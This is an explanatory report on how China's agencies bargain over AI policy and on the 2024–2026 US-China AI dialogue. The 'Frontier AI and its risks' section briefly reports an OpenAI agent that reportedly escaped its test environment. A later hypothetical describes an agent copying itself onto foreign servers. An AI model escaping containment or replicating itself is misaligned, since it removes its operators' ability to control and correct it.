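# Can China's security, military, industrial and planning agencies agree on frontier AI risk for talks with the United States?

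## What is the US-China AI dialogue, and what would agreement inside Beijing mean?

The US-China AI dialogue is a series of talks between the two governments on the risks and benefits of advanced artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to start it at their summit in Beijing in May 2026, and made the plans more definite during Xi's state visit to Washington that September. Many Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI: an internet regulator, the police, an intelligence service, the armed forces, economic planners, and ministries for industry, science, trade and diplomacy. They have different jobs and look for different dangers. China can keep a promise its negotiators make about AI only if the agencies that control the relevant systems comply.

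### What the two governments agreed

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, put the next round in November. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI. Both governments spoke of a "next" round because the first had already taken place in September, during their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

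Neither part of the AI agreement obliges anyone to test, delay or limit a model. The channel is the more practical part but also the vaguer one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the two countries also made a separate promise at the summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. A malfunction in a military AI system could plausibly fall under either arrangement, or under neither. On 24 November, a commentary on the Chinese financial news site Caixin still described the November round as due that month (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), roughly "What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?").

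### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build these models, not ministries. Their generality causes trouble for governments because one model can write software, look for flaws in other people's software, answer questions about viruses and help plan a supply line. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities...*, a mid-2026 analysis from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, describes the mismatch: "The technology is cross-domain, while the state remains organized by domain."

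Frontier AI risk is large-scale harm from such models. It can come about through misuse, loss of control or military accident.

Misuse is the easiest risk to picture. For example, a criminal gang could use a model to find weaknesses in the software that runs a power grid and write the code to break in. Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that misuse by non-state groups is the clearest opening for early cooperation, and that cyberattacks and biological misuse are the places to begin. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so this view comes from someone close to China's policy debate.

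Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. Xiao cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The people pursuing it eventually contained it, with help from an open model made by the Chinese developer Z.ai, so the episode was a near miss rather than a full loss of control.

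In a military accident, an AI system sorting radar and satellite data might misclassify an American exercise as an attack, leading Chinese commanders to respond. To Washington, the response would look unprovoked. Xiao worries that governments in this position would have little time or information to tell a technical failure from a deliberate strike.

The International AI Safety Report, as Xiao summarises it, divides the risks differently, into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic risks". Xiao includes jobs, education and the protection of children in systemic risks, and thinks this category may be the easiest one for a show of goodwill. That is probably right, and for the same reason a joint statement on children and AI would be weak evidence that China's police, planners and generals agree about anything harder.

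### The party-state and its agencies

The Communist Party directs both China's civilian government and its armed forces. Xi heads the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group of Party leaders at the top of this system. Below it, the civilian ministries answer to the State Council, China's cabinet, under Premier Li Qiang. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi also chairs, and neither the premier nor any civilian ministry is in its chain of command. An official who regulates chatbots and an officer who runs a missile brigade therefore have no common superior until very near the top, and in practice that superior is Xi.

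The Party also works inside the civilian half. The Carnegie analyst Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, stresses that real political power lies with the Party, which exercises it through committees within state bodies and through direct reporting lines. Many of those lines run to a Party commission, a high-level body that sets policy across several ministries, usually with one agency serving as its office. The internet regulator, for instance, is the office of the Party's cyberspace commission, whose chair, Cai Qi, is Xi's chief of staff. Ministries and agencies of the same rank have issued almost all of China's AI regulations, while the bodies above them give direction and approval and sometimes settle disputes.

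Sheehan and the Asia Society's analysts describe the main agencies in much the same way.

| Agency | Main job | Part in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates the internet and data | Leads on binding AI rules, including registration and testing of models before release |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy | Reportedly coordinates AI policy across ministries; leads the plan to spread AI through the economy |
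| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Runs industrial policy | Sets technical standards and co-signs the CAC's AI rules |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Plans and funds research | Advises top leaders on where the science is going, as the office of the Party's science commission |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) | Conducts diplomacy | Represents China in international AI talks |
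| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Manages trade | Controls exports and answers foreign sanctions |
| Ministry of Public Security (MPS) | Police | Pursues cybercrime and enforces network security |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Intelligence service | Takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities |
| PLA, under the CMC | Armed forces | Watches commercial AI for military uses and reports upward by its own route |

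Foreign visitors are also likely to meet the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research bodies that China presents abroad as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It has no formal place in the government, though Sheehan's contacts placed it under the NDRC. The association does not test models itself, but several of its members do.

The table makes Beijing's bureaucracy look more orderly than it is. The NDRC's coordinating role matters a great deal for any joint position, but it has the thinnest evidence of any entry. Sheehan reports that the leadership gave the NDRC this task after ChatGPT appeared, but the leadership never made it public, and Sheehan could not confirm how the coordination works or whether it works well. Sheehan calls parts of the whole account informed speculation, because outsiders see so little of the turf wars between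 agencies.

### Four meanings of agreement

Agreement among a government's agencies is called bureaucratic alignment. It is unrelated to "AI alignment", the effort to make models follow human intentions. Bureaucratic alignment can mean any of four things, and outsiders who observe one may assume the other three.

- Common wording: the agencies use the same phrases.
- Common assessment: they judge the danger alike, both how likely it is and how bad it would be.
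- Common mandate: they accept one negotiating position, including what the delegates may offer and what they must refuse.
- Carrying out: they do what the negotiators promised.

Suppose an agent built by a Chinese company escapes its test environment and starts copying itself onto servers abroad, and Beijing has promised to warn Washington of such events. The agencies have common wording, because all of them have said for months that AI must stay under human control. But they may disagree about what has happened. The MIIT might see a software fault for the company to fix, while the MSS might see a foreign operation. Even if they share an assessment and all consider the event grave, the agencies would lack a common mandate if the MSS objected to telling the Americans, which it could do because a warning would reveal what Chinese systems can do.

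An order from above can produce a mandate without a shared assessment. For example, the agencies might all accept that China will warn the United States within a day, even though half of them privately think the danger is imaginary. The warning may still never be sent if the company tells only the local police and they don't know whom to call. China can also carry out its promise without the other ministries ever agreeing on a phrase, a judgment or a position, if the CAC is in charge of the phone line and its duty officer calls Washington within the hour.

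The talks have already produced an announcement whose wording went further than its substance. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding on military AI, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Bessent first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the same interview he described a narrower rule, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The narrower rule would leave out most uses of targeting software and drones in daily operations, which the first would cover. Caixin's headline on the meeting attributed a broader position to Xi, that the two countries should keep AI under human control at all times.

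As Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work. The understanding is evidence that the two leaders used similar but loose wording. But it is not evidence that the PLA, the MFA and the CAC mean the same thing by "human control", or that any of them has changed a procedure.

The two governments can also keep a deal without sharing vocabulary. The White House announced in September that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's announcement of the same agreement used "artificial intelligence" throughout, but the dialogue still went ahead on paper.

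### The problem as the Asia Society put it

The Center for China Analysis ended its study by asking whether China can bring its "security, military, industrial, and planning systems into alignment," and which bureaucratic channels can turn frontier AI risk into language and priorities that reach the top leaders. Of the four meanings above, the first question is mostly about mandate and carrying out. The second is about assessment, because Xi cannot weigh a danger against economic growth or military strength if nobody has explained it in terms that allow the comparison.

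The Asia Society's analysts argue that China's foreign and commerce ministries can negotiate but lack the authority at home to bring the military, the security services or the planners into line. They also describe an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to test a frontier model tend not to be the people with power. They find the same gap in Washington, where several agencies can assess some of the risks but none is clearly responsible for deciding when a model needs government review. They argue that a leader's endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through.

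An order from Xi could in principle overcome much of the fragmentation on the Chinese side, but the analysts describe that fragmentation as deliberate. In their account, Xi has balanced responsibility for AI among several senior leaders since the 2022 Party congress rather than placing it under a single chain of command.

They accept that mistrust and strategic competition remain fundamental, and that bureaucracy is only part of the explanation. Xiao gives mistrust and competition more weight. On misuse, Xiao sees the main obstacles as political, and suggests that the governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a session. Sheehan questions how much depends on bilateral agreement, arguing that the actions that matter most for now are the ones each country takes at home. If that is correct, a modest exchange on how to test models could be useful even if only one or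 two Chinese agencies took part and the others were indifferent.

The public record does not yet show which of these views is correct. In early September 2026, Xiao observed that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific objectives for the talks. This could be because its agencies cannot agree, or because the government has agreed on a position but would rather hear Washington's proposals first.

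## How does China's party-state settle disputes between its own agencies?

Chinese ministries settle most of their disputes by bargaining, and send up to the Party's leaders only those they cannot settle themselves. They bargain because each organ of the party-state has a grade, or rank, and can give binding orders only to lower-grade bodies in its own line of command. The internet regulator (CAC), the planning agency (NDRC) and the ministries of industry (MIIT), science (MOST) and public security (MPS) all have ministerial grade, so none of them can order another to approve an AI model or hold one back. Provinces have the same grade as ministries, so regulators in Beijing also need cooperation from governments such as those of Zhejiang and Shanghai, where several leading AI developers have their headquarters.

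### Fragmented authoritarianism

The standard account of this system, known as "fragmented authoritarianism", comes from Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of decisions about energy projects. No institution stops the top leaders from deciding whatever they like, but below them a policy usually needs the consent of several bodies, none of which has authority over the rest. Lieberthal and Lampton (1992), in *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China*, describe this bargaining as negotiation over resources between units that can in effect veto each other. Policy therefore tends to change in small steps. Mertha (2009) explains in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* that the agencies that must carry out a policy also get their own interests written into it.

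Most of the evidence for bargaining between agencies comes from the economic agencies, where foreign researchers could interview officials in the 1980s, though rarely above the level of vice minister. Nobody had enough access to the police or the intelligence services to say much about them. The chapters on personnel, education and the armed forces in Lieberthal and Lampton's volume report far less bargaining. Bargaining seems to need something tangible to divide and a policy loose enough to leave room for a deal. Computing power, subsidies and the terms on which a company may release a model fit that description. Whether the Ministry of State Security will let a diplomat tell the Americans about a flaw in a Chinese system fits it much less well, so the theory is a much weaker guide there.

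Mertha's revision added officials with a marginal role in an issue, journalists and non-governmental organisations, who by 2009 had learned to use the gaps between agencies, often by redescribing the issue. In a fight over a dam near Dujiangyan, heritage officials had no standing while the argument was about developing China's western provinces. Once opponents had made it about protecting a 2,000-year-old irrigation system, the Cultural Relics Bureau and the Ministry of Culture could join in. Journalists and activists have much less room under Xi, but how an issue is described still matters. A dangerous model is the CAC's responsibility if officials see it as a source of harmful content, and the MIIT's if they see it as a faulty industrial product.

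Experts can still start such a process. In 2024, several prominent Chinese AI specialists pressed the government to create an AI safety institute so that China might join the international network of such institutes. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy competed for control of the institute through late summer and autumn. The result was CnAISDA, which left the existing institutions in place, roughly as the theory would predict.

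### How a dispute moves up

Suppose the CAC wants the power to suspend any model that helps testers design a pathogen, and the MIIT objects that a month's suspension could ruin a company over a fault its engineers could fix in a day. There is a formal process for settling such a dispute.

1. One agency drafts the rule, in this case the CAC. It can't simply leave the MIIT out. Under China's Legislation Law, a matter within the remit of two or more State Council departments needs either a regulation from the State Council itself or a rule that the departments issue jointly.
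2. The CAC circulates the draft to the other agencies for written comment, and normally publishes a version for the public to comment on as well. Each agency that is to issue the rule has to agree to it. The MIIT can refuse, or ask for changes, or take a long time to reply.
3. If the two still disagree, the lead agency sets out both sides' reasons, adds a recommendation and sends the matter up to the State Council. A vice premier may then call the ministers together. This works best when both ministries answer to the same vice premier, and the CAC and the MIIT do not.
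4. A dispute that crosses the line between Party and government, or touches a priority of Xi's, can go to a Party commission. The commission's office prepares the papers for that meeting, and one of the quarrelling agencies may itself be that office.
5. What remains goes to the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, and in practice to Xi.

A senior leader can end this process early by writing an instruction on a report. Few disputes need to reach the top, because ministers who expect to lose there have a reason to settle at a lower level.

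### From leading groups to commissions

The bodies at the fourth step used to be more obscure. In the 1980s the Party ran each broad field through a "leading group", usually headed by a member of the Politburo, the body of senior leaders from which the Standing Committee comes. Carol Lee Hamrin's chapter in Lieberthal and Lampton's book describes groups that appeared on no organisation chart and had no publicly announced members. They prepared decisions for the top leaders and settled some disputes that ministries could not. Hamrin found that personal relationships mattered so much at this level that the bargaining model no longer explained how it worked.

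In March 2018 the Party turned the leading groups for reform, cyberspace, finance and economics, and foreign affairs into commissions. The change gave them firmer legal and political standing and extended their mandate beyond coordination to designing policy and checking that ministries carried it out. Another reorganisation in March 2023 set up the Central Science and Technology Commission, which Sheehan describes as a revival of an older body. The Ministry of Science and Technology became its office and gave up some peripheral work, such as agricultural science.

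Commissions make it easier to settle a dispute within one field, but frontier AI falls into several. The CAC works for Cai Qi's cyberspace commission, and MOST works for Ding Xuexiang's science commission. Cai and Ding both sit on the Standing Committee, and neither can give the other orders. If their commissions had a serious dispute, the two would have to strike a deal or take it to Xi. So the reforms removed some of the bargaining among ministries but may have moved the rest to a higher level.

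### Who oversees what

The Asia Society analysts and Sheehan give similar accounts of the four leaders below Xi and Premier Li Qiang who matter most for civilian AI policy.

| Leader | Party rank | Responsibilities that bear on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cai Qi | Standing Committee, fifth | Xi's chief of staff; chairs the cyberspace commission above the CAC; has a post in the national security commission |
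| Ding Xuexiang | Standing Committee, sixth | Executive vice premier; economic planning, public finance and science; chairs the science commission |
| He Lifeng | Politburo | Vice premier; finance, domestic commerce and trade talks with the United States; runs the office of the finance and economics commission |
| Zhang Guoqing | Politburo | Vice premier; industry and state-owned companies, including the MIIT's work |

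Officials sometimes have influence over agencies they don't formally oversee. The NDRC formally falls under Ding, but He Lifeng spent years there as vice-chair and then chair, and Sheehan describes its current head, Zheng Shanjie, as He Lifeng's protégé. An American who reached an understanding with He Lifeng might therefore find NDRC officials willing to listen, but not necessarily officials at the CAC, where Cai has more influence.

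All four appear to have kept their positions through the autumn of 2026. On 21 October, Wang (2026) gave Ding his usual titles in *丁薛祥会见2026年国际科学理事会中期会员大会暨北京科学对话部分外宾*, a report on Ding's meeting with foreign scientists. According to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses integration of sci-tech and industrial innovation* (2026), He Lifeng was still a vice premier in early November, when he called for more financial support for AI and computing networks along with "risk prevention and control". A few days later Zhang was touring factories in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses sustained improvement in industrial innovation capacity* (2026). In June the State Council gave Cai an additional post as president of the National Academy of Governance, which trains officials, according to Xinhua.

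More posts have changed hands one level down, among the deputies who do much of the work between agencies. In June, Xinhua reported a new deputy head at the NDRC, Yue Xiuhu, and a new vice minister at MOST, Zhang Guangjun. In September, two of the agencies that write AI rules also got new deputies. Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026) named Zhang Yongjun as a deputy director of the CAC, replacing Niu Yibing, and Yu Xiaohui as a vice minister at the MIIT. Xinhua also reported that the MPS gained a vice minister, Lyu Wuqin, on 27 November.

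Yue's appointment is the most interesting of these because officials who have worked for both planners and police can make it easier for the two to agree. Caixin reported that Yue moved from the NDRC to Yunnan province in 2020, took a counter-terrorism post at the MPS in 2024, and has now returned to the NDRC. But the notice did not give Yue's portfolio, and there is no sign yet that it includes AI.

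### The NDRC as coordinator

The NDRC, if any agency, is supposed to keep AI disputes from reaching the top. The leadership made it the coordinator in an unpublished decision, which Sheehan links to a rethinking of the balance between control and development. The government had cracked down on its technology companies from 2020 to 2022, and then ChatGPT showed how far behind the United States they were. By giving the job to the economic planners when the CAC already wrote the rules, the leadership gave more weight to development.

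Accounts of how the coordination works are fragmentary. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a cross-government working group, but could not confirm it. The Asia Society analysts describe task forces that borrow staff from other ministries and local planning commissions. They also mention a reported leading group on semiconductors with its office at the NDRC, and an AI organisation within it under Huang Ru, a microelectronics scientist and NDRC vice-chair. Huang may be the vice-chair Sheehan heard about, though neither source makes that connection.

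The signatures on published rules are better evidence. Sheehan notes that the NDRC has appeared as the second signatory on key regulations since mid-2023. The National Data Administration, which the government created under the NDRC in 2023, also took over some of the CAC's power over data. Its first director came from the CAC, and Sheehan suggests this may have been a political compromise.

The NDRC can call meetings and propose wording, and its influence over funding gives ministries a reason to listen, but it does not outrank the other agencies. If the CAC refuses to change its position, the NDRC has to take the matter to someone senior to them both. The NDRC is also an odd choice to settle safety disputes, because it is responsible for spreading AI through the economy and so has a stake in the result.

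### The generative AI rules of 2023

China's first rules for chatbots and image generators are the best public example of how a draft moves through the system. The CAC published its draft *Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The final *Interim Measures* are dated 10 July and took effect on 15 August. The CAC issued them with the NDRC, the Ministry of Education, MOST, the MIIT, the MPS and the National Radio and Television Administration.

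| Subject | CAC draft, April | Seven-agency text, July |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The provider must be able to guarantee that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | The provider must take effective measures to improve the data in these respects |
| Forbidden output | The provider must filter it, and within three months retrain the model or otherwise prevent a repeat | The provider must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no three-month limit |
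| Research | No explicit exemption | The rules do not apply to companies, universities and institutes that offer no service to the public in mainland China |

The April clause on training data was nearly impossible to obey. A large model learns from billions of pages of text, much of it opinion, fiction or error, and no company could guarantee that all of it was true. A regulator could therefore have found any developer in breach at any time. The July wording requires effort, which a company can document. The change on research matters just as much, because it lets a laboratory train and test a powerful model for its own use without being subject to these rules. That was a sensible concession for ordinary chatbots, but it leaves a gap for frontier AI, since some loss-of-control dangers arise inside the developer's own systems before there is any public service.

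The agencies also dropped the draft's own fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and added passages encouraging work on chips, algorithms and shared computing power. But the CAC kept the rules it cared about most. Models still may not produce content that threatens state power or the political system, and services that could shape public opinion still need a security assessment and registration. This looks like a bargain in which the CAC kept political control of content and the economic and science ministries got more freedom to develop AI.

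The softer text does not prove that those ministries demanded the changes, because companies and academics could also comment on the April draft. The CAC may also have been following the Politburo, which on 28 April called for attention to the development of general-purpose AI and to an environment for innovation, while guarding against risks. Probably the ministries did ask for changes and the CAC did follow the Politburo's lead, since ministries can infer from a signal from above which requests are now safe to make. The agencies' comments on the draft are not public, so outsiders cannot tell who was responsible for the changes.

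Responsibility for the rules on ethics reviews for AI research shifted more obviously from one ministry to another. MOST led the early push for them, but Sheehan reports that the MIIT had taken the lead by the time they became a final regulation in 2025.

### Has Xi made the bargaining unimportant?

Many China watchers would say this picture is out of date. Lieberthal and Oksenberg were writing about a time when leaders wanted officials to argue. Lieberthal and Lampton say the leaders of the 1980s purged and demoted fewer people for backing losing proposals, which made others bolder. Xi has gone the other way. Commissions now sit above the ministries, Xi has removed many senior officials, and the preferred way of making policy is officially called "top-level design". In October 2026 the Party's Central Committee devoted a full meeting to Party discipline, and its communiqué called for stronger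 "centralised and unified leadership".

This argument is right that no minister will openly refuse a clear order from Xi on AI. But that was already true of earlier top leaders, and the older theory allowed for it, claiming only that authority "below the very peak" was fragmented. The disagreement is about the much larger number of questions on which the leader has given no clear order.

The best test so far is military-civil fusion, Xi's programme to get the armed forces and civilian industry to share technology. Lim (2021), in *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, chose it because central control had every advantage there. Xi made it a national strategy and in January 2017 set up a commission for it, which he chaired. His predecessor, Hu Jintao, had failed to create even a coordinating body between the government and the military. Even so, Lim found that the NDRC, the military and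 the agency that oversees state-owned companies did not seem to want the same things. About a dozen defence conglomerates still controlled research, production and procurement in their own fields.

Lim thought it was too early to say whether Xi had failed, and that the leadership might have deliberately left room for local initiative. Lim's evidence is several years old and concerns an industrial policy with large sums at stake, where bargaining is probably strongest. Still, if Xi's own chairmanship did not bring these agencies together, an AI dialogue handled by the foreign and trade ministries is unlikely to do so automatically. Brødsgaard, another scholar of Chinese politics, calls the system "integrated fragmentation", meaning that a strong Party holds together agencies with competing aims. That description seems to fit the evidence better than either a pure command system or a free-for-all.

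Xi's attention is also limited. Xi has handed the chair of the cyberspace commission to Cai, and Ding has chaired the science commission from the start, so the two commissions closest to AI do most of their business without Xi in the chair. Everyone at this level also has other work. According to Xi's speech to the October meeting, Xi led the group that drafted the decision on Party discipline, with Cai as one of three deputies. The group first met in full on 6 February, and the Central Committee adopted the text at the end of October. If a document central to Xi's programme takes almost nine months to draft, the reporting threshold for an AI incident will probably have to wait behind other work, unless an actual incident makes it more urgent.

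Xi also depends on what the agencies choose to report. In the 1980s Premier Zhao Ziyang set up research institutes partly to avoid relying on the ministries for information, according to Nina Halpern's chapter in Lieberthal and Lampton's volume. Tighter discipline may have made this problem worse, because an official who fears punishment has less reason to report that a favoured company's model failed a safety test. Such an official also has less reason to oppose a policy openly, so the agencies could look united from outside even when they disagree.

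Even a firm decision from the top needs detail before it changes what ministries do. Melanie Manion, in a chapter on the retirement of officials, found that mid-level bureaucrats treated a vague or flexible policy as if there were no policy. They complied when leaders made the instructions specific and removed the risk of acting on them. Xi's statement that AI should always remain under human control is similarly vague. It does not specify which models the CAC should hold back or how quickly the MIIT should require companies to report failures. The two agencies will have to bargain over these questions until someone with enough rank decides them.

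## Who has spoken for China in the AI talks so far?

Diplomats led China's side in its first AI talks with the United States, in May 2024. He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles trade negotiations with Washington, has led it since September 2026. None of the participants China has publicly named came from the police, the intelligence service or the armed forces.

### Geneva, May 2024

The Chinese and US governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Sheehan lists China's delegation in the order used by the official Chinese summary: the MFA, MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, the MIIT and the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, the Party's foreign policy body. Including the commission was unusual because China has historically left most of its diplomacy to state organisations. The US delegation came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce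 Department, and Sheehan believes no other US agencies were represented.

The MFA led for China through its Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, which handles relations with the United States and its neighbours rather than technology. China's technical agencies played a supporting role. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter article from May 2026, infers that Beijing saw the talks mostly as a way to steady the wider relationship, as it had seen earlier talks on climate. Washington, by contrast, put the National Security Council and the State Department jointly in charge and sent senior officials who work on AI safety and critical technologies.

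The meeting produced no joint statement, project or set of rules. The Chinese delegates objected strongly to American export controls on AI chips, although their delegate list included no one from MOFCOM, the ministry that responds to such controls. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China. Geopolitechs takes this to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights. If that is right, the complaint partly concerned the police, who weren't represented on the list either.

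An official list shows which agencies a government is willing to present, and security officials may have helped write the delegation's instructions without travelling. But people in Beijing who had not heard the discussion would still have had to approve any promise about police or intelligence work.

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister at MOST and former AI scientist, to the AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who oversees the MIIT, to the Paris summit in 2025. Sheehan links the difference to the Paris summit's weaker emphasis on safety and to how China was invited. The Paris organisers invited China early and at leader level, whereas Chinese leaders believed that the British invitation had come at the last minute. China's choice of representative is therefore an unreliable guide to which agency has the most influence at home, because it also depends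 on the host and how it invites China.

### Two years without a round

President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks between the Geneva talks and the Beijing summit of May 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina.

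Meanwhile, academics and retired officials made the public case for talks. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume at Davos in January 2026. A month later, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. They do not speak for the government, but some described terms China might accept. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai favoured exchanging incident reports and methods for testing models, provided both sides shared theirs. Cai thought China would not let itself be "folded passively" into testing or compliance rules that the United States had written alone.

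### Beijing, May 2026

The MFA was still speaking publicly for China about the talks when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Guo did not give an agenda or name any participants, and the White House had made no formal announcement by then.

Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would draw up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminal and terrorist groups. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competitor, but added a moment later that "we want to have some guardrails." Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety. Aisafetychina took this as a sign that China might discuss more than the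 spread of models to criminals.

Economic officials had already begun to take over. Sheehan mentions reports that Liao Min, a vice minister of finance, talked with Bessent before Trump arrived about setting up the dialogue. China's finance ministry has little to do with AI policy, so it was probably involved because it is the US Treasury's counterpart. Bessent predicted that the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July at the latest, but they began on 20 September.

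### New York and Washington, September 2026

The September exchange was part of a round of trade negotiations. Caixin named three principals at the opening session in New York: He Lifeng for China, and Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, for the United States. They met for about eight hours at JPMorgan's headquarters and discussed AI along with tariffs and other trade business. Neither side seems to have published a full list of delegates, so it is unclear whether anyone from the CAC, MOST or the MIIT attended.

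The Americans said more about the meeting than the Chinese did. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reported that the officials discussed a communication channel for concerns about AI. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported that Bessent called the whole meeting "very successful". The first Chinese accounts confirmed little more than that the trade teams had talked about AI. Lü Ningsi, a commentator for the broadcaster Phoenix TV, said that the Americans had proposed both the dialogue and the channel and had kept chip export controls off the dialogue's agenda. Lü thought the difference in tone was normal, since Washington likes to advertise results and Beijing avoids committing to details early.

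On 24 September MOFCOM spokesperson He Yadong called the exchange the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", in Global Times' English version. That wording is accurate despite the earlier talks in Geneva. Four days later, MOFCOM's department for the Americas went further in a written statement. It said the two sides had established an AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, with He Lifeng and Bessent as their respective leads, and had just held its first session. On that account, the 2026 dialogue is a new body rather than a second meeting of the Geneva one, and attending the Geneva talks does not entitle an agency to a seat.

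AI is the seventh of ten subjects in the MOFCOM statement and gets three sentences. The statement is more specific about agriculture. MOFCOM and the US Trade Representative's office will jointly lead a working group that includes the relevant regulators from both countries and will first meet by the end of 2026. The AI dialogue has two political leads and a deadline, but the statement assigns no ministry to run it and does not commit regulators to attending. Either the agencies had not yet settled who would do the work on AI, or they had and saw no reason to say so.

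### Two names for one dialogue

Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement during Xi's state visit from 23 to 25 September. When they met on the 24th, Xi proposed that the two sides "continue AI dialogue" and together guard against misuse or malicious use of the technology, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). His proposal would cover misuse by criminals and terrorists, but it does not mention loss of control over AI systems.

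The two governments then each published their own summary. The passages on AI are nearly identical in English, so officials must have negotiated them together, which makes the remaining differences more interesting.

| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September | MOFCOM, 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue | AI dialogue |
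| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | Before the end of November |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same | The same |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | For AI incidents |
| Leads | Not given | Not given | He Lifeng and Bessent |
| Place in government | Not given | Not given | Under the trade consultation mechanism |

The difference in name probably matters least. But the American term, "superintelligence", ordinarily means a system far more capable than people in technical use, and no government has said it is limiting the talks to such systems. A Chinese official who wanted to argue that an accident with a less capable model fell outside the channel could cite the American wording, but not the Chinese wording, as an excuse.

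MOFCOM's additions matter more because they place the dialogue within the trade negotiations and identify who is in charge of it, which the two leaders' summaries do not. None of the three texts defines an incident, names the office that would receive a warning, or mentions testing models. Bessent has repeatedly talked about testing, but according to the published texts, China has agreed only to exchange views.

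### Did the November exchange take place?

Neither government appears to have announced a separate exchange in November, and no list of participants has emerged. Officials could still have met privately, or counted their conversations at the Shenzhen summit as the round they had promised.

The weeks before Shenzhen offer some support for the second possibility. On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the summit would "advance" the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. In the account of the same event in 凤凰网 (Phoenix), *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), Ambassador Xie calls in general terms for more cooperation on trade, technology and culture, while the specific plans for AI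 come from Bessent.

He Lifeng spoke with Bessent and Greer by video on 6 November, when the deadline was less than four weeks away. Xinhua's summary of the call covers trade, including the Chinese side's serious concerns about recent American economic restrictions, and does not mention AI. The two teams may have discussed AI anyway, since these summaries are short and selective, but the summary gives no sign that the November round was close to ready.

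Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports Trump's warning there that regulation could hold back innovation and Xi's call for AI to remain under human control. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), even though the White House had announced the term as agreed two months earlier. Bessent afterwards described an understanding on military AI. Five days later Caixin's commentary still treated the November dialogue as upcoming, so at least one well-informed Chinese outlet did not think the summit had replaced it.

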